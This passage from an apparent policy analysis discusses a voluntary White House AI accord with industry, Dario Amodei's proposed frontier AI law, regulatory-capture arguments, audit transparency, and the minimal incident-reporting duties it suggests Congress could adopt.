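The administration wants to keep the system voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. Even people who worry a lot about AI can see some advantages in the accord. The companies signed within months of the incidents, and they can change a control that doesn't work without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule.

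Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit.

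The charge has some basis. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion and 20% from one with $100 million. But Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, few of which are small, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic as well. A better objection is that a wait of two or three months could use up much of the lead over open-weight models in hacking, which AISI estimates is only months, if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

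Companies can also capture voluntary rules. ARI and the other organisations used the same phrase about the White House's unpublished framework, arguing that showing it only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Capture depends less on whether rules are binding than on who writes them and who can read them. A public, binding rule that exempts small developers would probably favour large developers less than a secret, voluntary one.

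The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". The patchy public record of the 2023 White House commitments supports this. The new accord is better designed than those commitments because it requires auditors and now has dates, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

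Some senators have sought an antitrust exemption for companies that coordinate on safety. In the House, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, *The Great American AI Act*, refers to weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risks. The draft defines artificial intelligence to include systems that learn from experience and improve with more data. That definition would cover an ordinary spam filter, so any duties meant for frontier developers need a narrower category.

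Congress could start with a short law that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to a named office, keep the relevant logs, and publish a summary of each audit. These duties would cost little and leave companies free to choose their own controls, which is sensible while nobody knows which controls work best. Giving the government the power to block a training run, as Amodei wants, would be a much bigger step. Congress would first have to solve the problem of the classified threshold, because a developer can't effectively appeal a decision if it isn't allowed to see the standard behind it.
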